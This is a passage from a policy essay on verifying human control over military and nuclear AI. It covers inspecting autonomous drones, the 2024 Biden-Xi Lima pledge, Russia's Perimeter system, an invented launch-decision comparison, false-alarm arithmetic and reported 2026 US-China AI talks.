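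If examiners had working software, they could test it as well as list the drone's parts. They could show it 1,000 images of tanks, ambulances, farm vehicles and people, and record which ones it would attack. The results would apply only to that version, but they would provide measured error rates instead of a vague claim about "AI targeting".

Physical access helps investigators a great deal. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2023) inspected military cargo on two merchant ships that a European naval operation had seized, and determined that one of the ships had delivered military equipment to Benghazi before. The panel could also question governments, and in 2021 it reported that some states had repeatedly failed to answer properly. A body monitoring autonomous weapons could likewise ask a state which mode its crew had enabled, and publish any refusal to answer. A state that wanted to clear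 itself could release its own record of the attack.

Such a body wouldn't necessarily need the consensus that governs the Geneva talks. In 2016 the UN General Assembly voted, over Russia's objections, to set up a body that collects evidence of crimes in Syria, and it worked for years without access to the country. Getting drones to examine may be harder than getting the votes, because an army that captures an enemy drone wants to learn how to jam or deceive it, and won't want the enemy to read its findings in a public report. The body might have to wait some months before publishing technical details, or examine the drones in the captor's own laboratory.

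## The American and Chinese pledge on nuclear weapons

The United States and China have affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they have neither defined that control nor arranged any way to check it. A check would have to work before a launch, because findings made afterward would probably come too late to matter. Investigating drone wreckage, by contrast, can still help prevent later attacks.

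Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made this pledge in Lima on 16 November 2024. They don't appear to have signed anything. Each government published its own account of the meeting, and the pledge is one sentence in each.

### The two governments' accounts

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The main Chinese account, the Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), uses the same words, except that the presidents "stressed" the need. It also omits a sentence in the White House readout about developing military AI prudently and responsibly.

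The second difference lasted only a few hours. A Chinese spokesperson then published a longer version, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), which uses "affirmed" and includes the sentence on military AI. The two governments now agree, at least in English, on what their presidents said.

The sentence both governments published is weaker than some headlines suggested. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) described an agreement that humans, not AI, would make any decision to deploy nuclear weapons. The sentence affirms the need for human control but doesn't promise to maintain it. It also doesn't mention AI, although both governments placed it in a passage about AI.

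Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, made modest claims for the pledge. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he called it the first such statement by the two countries and a basic principle to build on. He said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons. When a reporter asked what had changed since China recently declined to join a declaration in Seoul on the same subject, Sullivan left that for China to explain. He also said he had no assurance that President-elect Donald Trump would carry the agreement forward.

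### The commitment of 2022 and Russia's position

The United States, Britain and France had already made a broader commitment in July 2022, in a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They pledged to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself, while the 2022 commitment also covers the warning and advice that reach a leader ("informing") and what happens to the order afterwards ("executing").

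Even the longer version lets each government judge which actions are critical. A government could decide that software which filters out false radar signals is merely technical, though its leader might never hear about the signals removed. The American defence authorisation act for 2025 is more specific about how a nuclear decision is carried out. It states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to execute the president's decision.

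Russia doesn't seem to have made an equivalent commitment on AI. Its nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. The doctrine also allows their use if there is "reliable" information that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia, but it doesn't specify whether a person has to judge whether the information is reliable.

Russia also has the best-known example of partial automation, a Soviet system called Perimeter, which a Russian missile commander said in 2011 was still in service. By most accounts, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, it would pass the power to launch to a few officers in a bunker. The officers would decide whether to launch, but the system would determine when they received that power.

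### One launch decision in two states

Suppose the two rivals introduced at the beginning have both made the Lima pledge, and each receives a warning of missiles that would take about thirty minutes to arrive. The table shows how each of them handles it. (Both systems are invented.)

| Minutes after the warning | Step | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Early warning | Officers compare satellite and radar data | AI combines the data and reports an attack |
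| 4 | Advice | Generals explain how sure they are, and why | AI displays a confidence of 99.9 per cent |
| 7 | Planning | Staff present several options, including waiting | AI presents the plan it ranks highest |
| 10 | Decision | The leader orders a launch | The leader approves the plan |
| 11 | Transmission | Officers check the leader's codes and send the order | Software checks the codes and sends the order |
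| 13 | Launch | Two crew members turn their keys | Missiles launch when the order arrives |

Both states can claim to have kept the pledge, because a person made the decision at minute 10. Under the 2022 wording, the second state would find it hard to claim compliance in any of the other rows. It could still argue that the leader's approval counted as human involvement in the whole process, but that is a strained reading of "all actions".

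A Soviet false alarm in September 1983 shows why the first row matters. A warning system reported five American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds, which the system registered as launches. The second state has nobody in Petrov's job. Its leader could refuse to launch, but would have only a few minutes to decide and no independent evidence to check the warning against.

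The confidence score may mislead the leader as well. Say the software examines 1,000 ambiguous signals a year and mistakes one in 1,000 for an attack, while the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 200. It would raise about 200 false alarms for every true one. An alarm would then have roughly a 0.5 per cent chance of being real, even though the software was right about 99.9 per cent of the harmless signals. (These figures are invented too, and the chance of a real attack would be higher in a crisis.)

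A leader could also decide in advance. Suppose the second state's leader orders the system to launch by itself if nuclear explosions destroy the capital. The leader would have made a decision, and could say that a human controlled the launch. The radar-hunting munition raises the same dispute, because an officer decides to use it before anyone knows which radar it will hit.

The narrow Lima wording has some merit, though. Better software might recognise false alarms that tired officers miss, or give a leader several more minutes to think, so a pledge that kept AI out of early warning altogether could make an accidental war more likely. But the Lima pledge doesn't address whether people can still challenge the software's conclusion, which is what a rival needs to know.

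### Why inspectors won't see the command software

Nuclear command software is probably the last thing a state would show a rival. Someone who understood how it authenticates orders might be able to block or forge them. Even a general description of the delays between warning and launch would help an enemy plan a first strike. Earlier treaties let inspectors count missiles and warheads, but not examine command systems.

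China would have more to lose from disclosure than the United States. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. A state with fewer weapons depends more on retaliating with those that survive an attack, so any hint about how to interrupt the order to retaliate is more dangerous to it. China also hasn't formally detailed its arsenal, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, and would be unlikely to start by disclosing its software.

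Hashes would not solve this problem, because a rival would first have to read the program or trust whoever approved it, and a second system might still send the same order.

### What rivals can tell each other instead

Sullivan distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them, from risk reduction, which aims to prevent mistakes and miscalculation. The measures available for the Lima pledge are forms of risk reduction. Diplomats usually call them confidence-building measures, because they help each side interpret the other's conduct without proving compliance.

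In exchanges on doctrine, each government could explain whether it counts each step in the table as part of "the decision". The answers would be declared standards. A rival could at least learn from them that it had understood the pledge differently, but it would have little means of telling whether they were true.

A state could disclose that at least two people must act between the leader's order and the launch, without revealing who or where they are. The United States publishes an outline of its procedure, in which only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons and officers authenticate the order. China has published much less, and may worry that naming the people who must approve a launch would tell an enemy whom to kill first.

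In a joint exercise, officers from both sides could work through an invented false alarm without using real software. If the Chinese team asked for a second human opinion at minute 2 and the American team only at minute 7, they would have found a difference that does not show in the pledge. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or escalate a war are still lacking. Joint exercises would be one way to write them. But each side would presumably be on its best behaviour, and officers under real attack may act differently.

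**Notification of incidents** has the longest record. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. Since 1988 they have also promised at least 24 hours' notice of launches of long-range ballistic missiles. China gave the United States some advance notice when it fired a missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

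Rivals can check a launch notification fairly well, because their satellites will detect the missile whether or not anyone announced it. But outsiders may never learn of a false alarm inside a command system. Notifications can also fail to reach the people who need them. In 1995 Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket, but the message didn't reach the radar crews, and the alarm went up to President Yeltsin.

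### A promise without inspection

The two countries have made a nuclear promise before that neither could verify. In 1998 Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed not to target their nuclear weapons at each other. Missile crews can load new targets within minutes, so the agreement hardly changed what would happen in a war.

The Lima pledge has a better chance of being kept, because secretly breaking it would bring less benefit than hiding plutonium, which gives a state a bomb. A leader who lets a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war mainly gives up power and risks national destruction through a software error. Most leaders would want to keep this decision with or without a pledge. That supports Sullivan's view that the risk wasn't imminent, but it also means that the pledge required both governments to give up very little.

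The temptation to automate is stronger for a government that expects an enemy to kill its leaders before they can respond. This fear led to Perimeter, and faster missiles could revive it. A public pledge may help officials who oppose automation, since they can say the president has already ruled it out. It also gives the other government a reason to ask questions. These effects are modest and depend on officials knowing what the president ruled out.

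### The dialogue of 2026

At the White House in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on an alert system for serious AI incidents, although Trump had been reluctant to accept new limits on AI. Xi proposed continuing the AI dialogue and jointly preventing misuse, according to China's account, as reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aims on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". A week later, public statements still didn't show who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds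 Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, so the public has to rely on each side's remarks. The table compares these remarks with the 2024 pledge.

| Source | What humans should control or take part in |
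|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Xi, November 2026 | AI in general |
| Bessent, November 2026 | "Any military decisions" that AI makes, but also only "major military actions" |
| Trump, November 2026 | Unspecified "joint guardrails" |
| United States, as reported from Geneva | Autonomous weapons, as a subject the presidents discussed |

Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the remark from the state news agency Xinhua. It is broader than anything Bessent described, but Xinhua reported it as Xi's own proposal, whereas in 2024 both governments attributed the pledge on nuclear weapons to both presidents.

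Bessent described the pledge in two ways in an interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first description would cover the radar-hunting munition, but the second probably would not, since one attack on one radar is hardly a major operation. Both cover a nuclear launch. However, involvement is a weaker requirement than control, because an officer who only passes on a machine's order is involved without controlling the decision.

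The last row of the table is the least certain. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster, attributes it to the Guardian's report on the treaty conference in Geneva that week. Trump's own announcement gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

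Russia joined the United States and China in Shenzhen for a separate statement. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three presidents reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it. The declaration doesn't mention AI or human control. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

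Even so, this dialogue is the obvious place to ask Russia to accept the sentence that China accepted in Lima. The United States and China could put their alert channel to a more practical use by agreeing that a false missile warning produced by AI is a serious incident, and that whoever has one must report it within an hour. They would not need to define human control first, but each would still have to trust the other to report false alarms that no outsider had seen.
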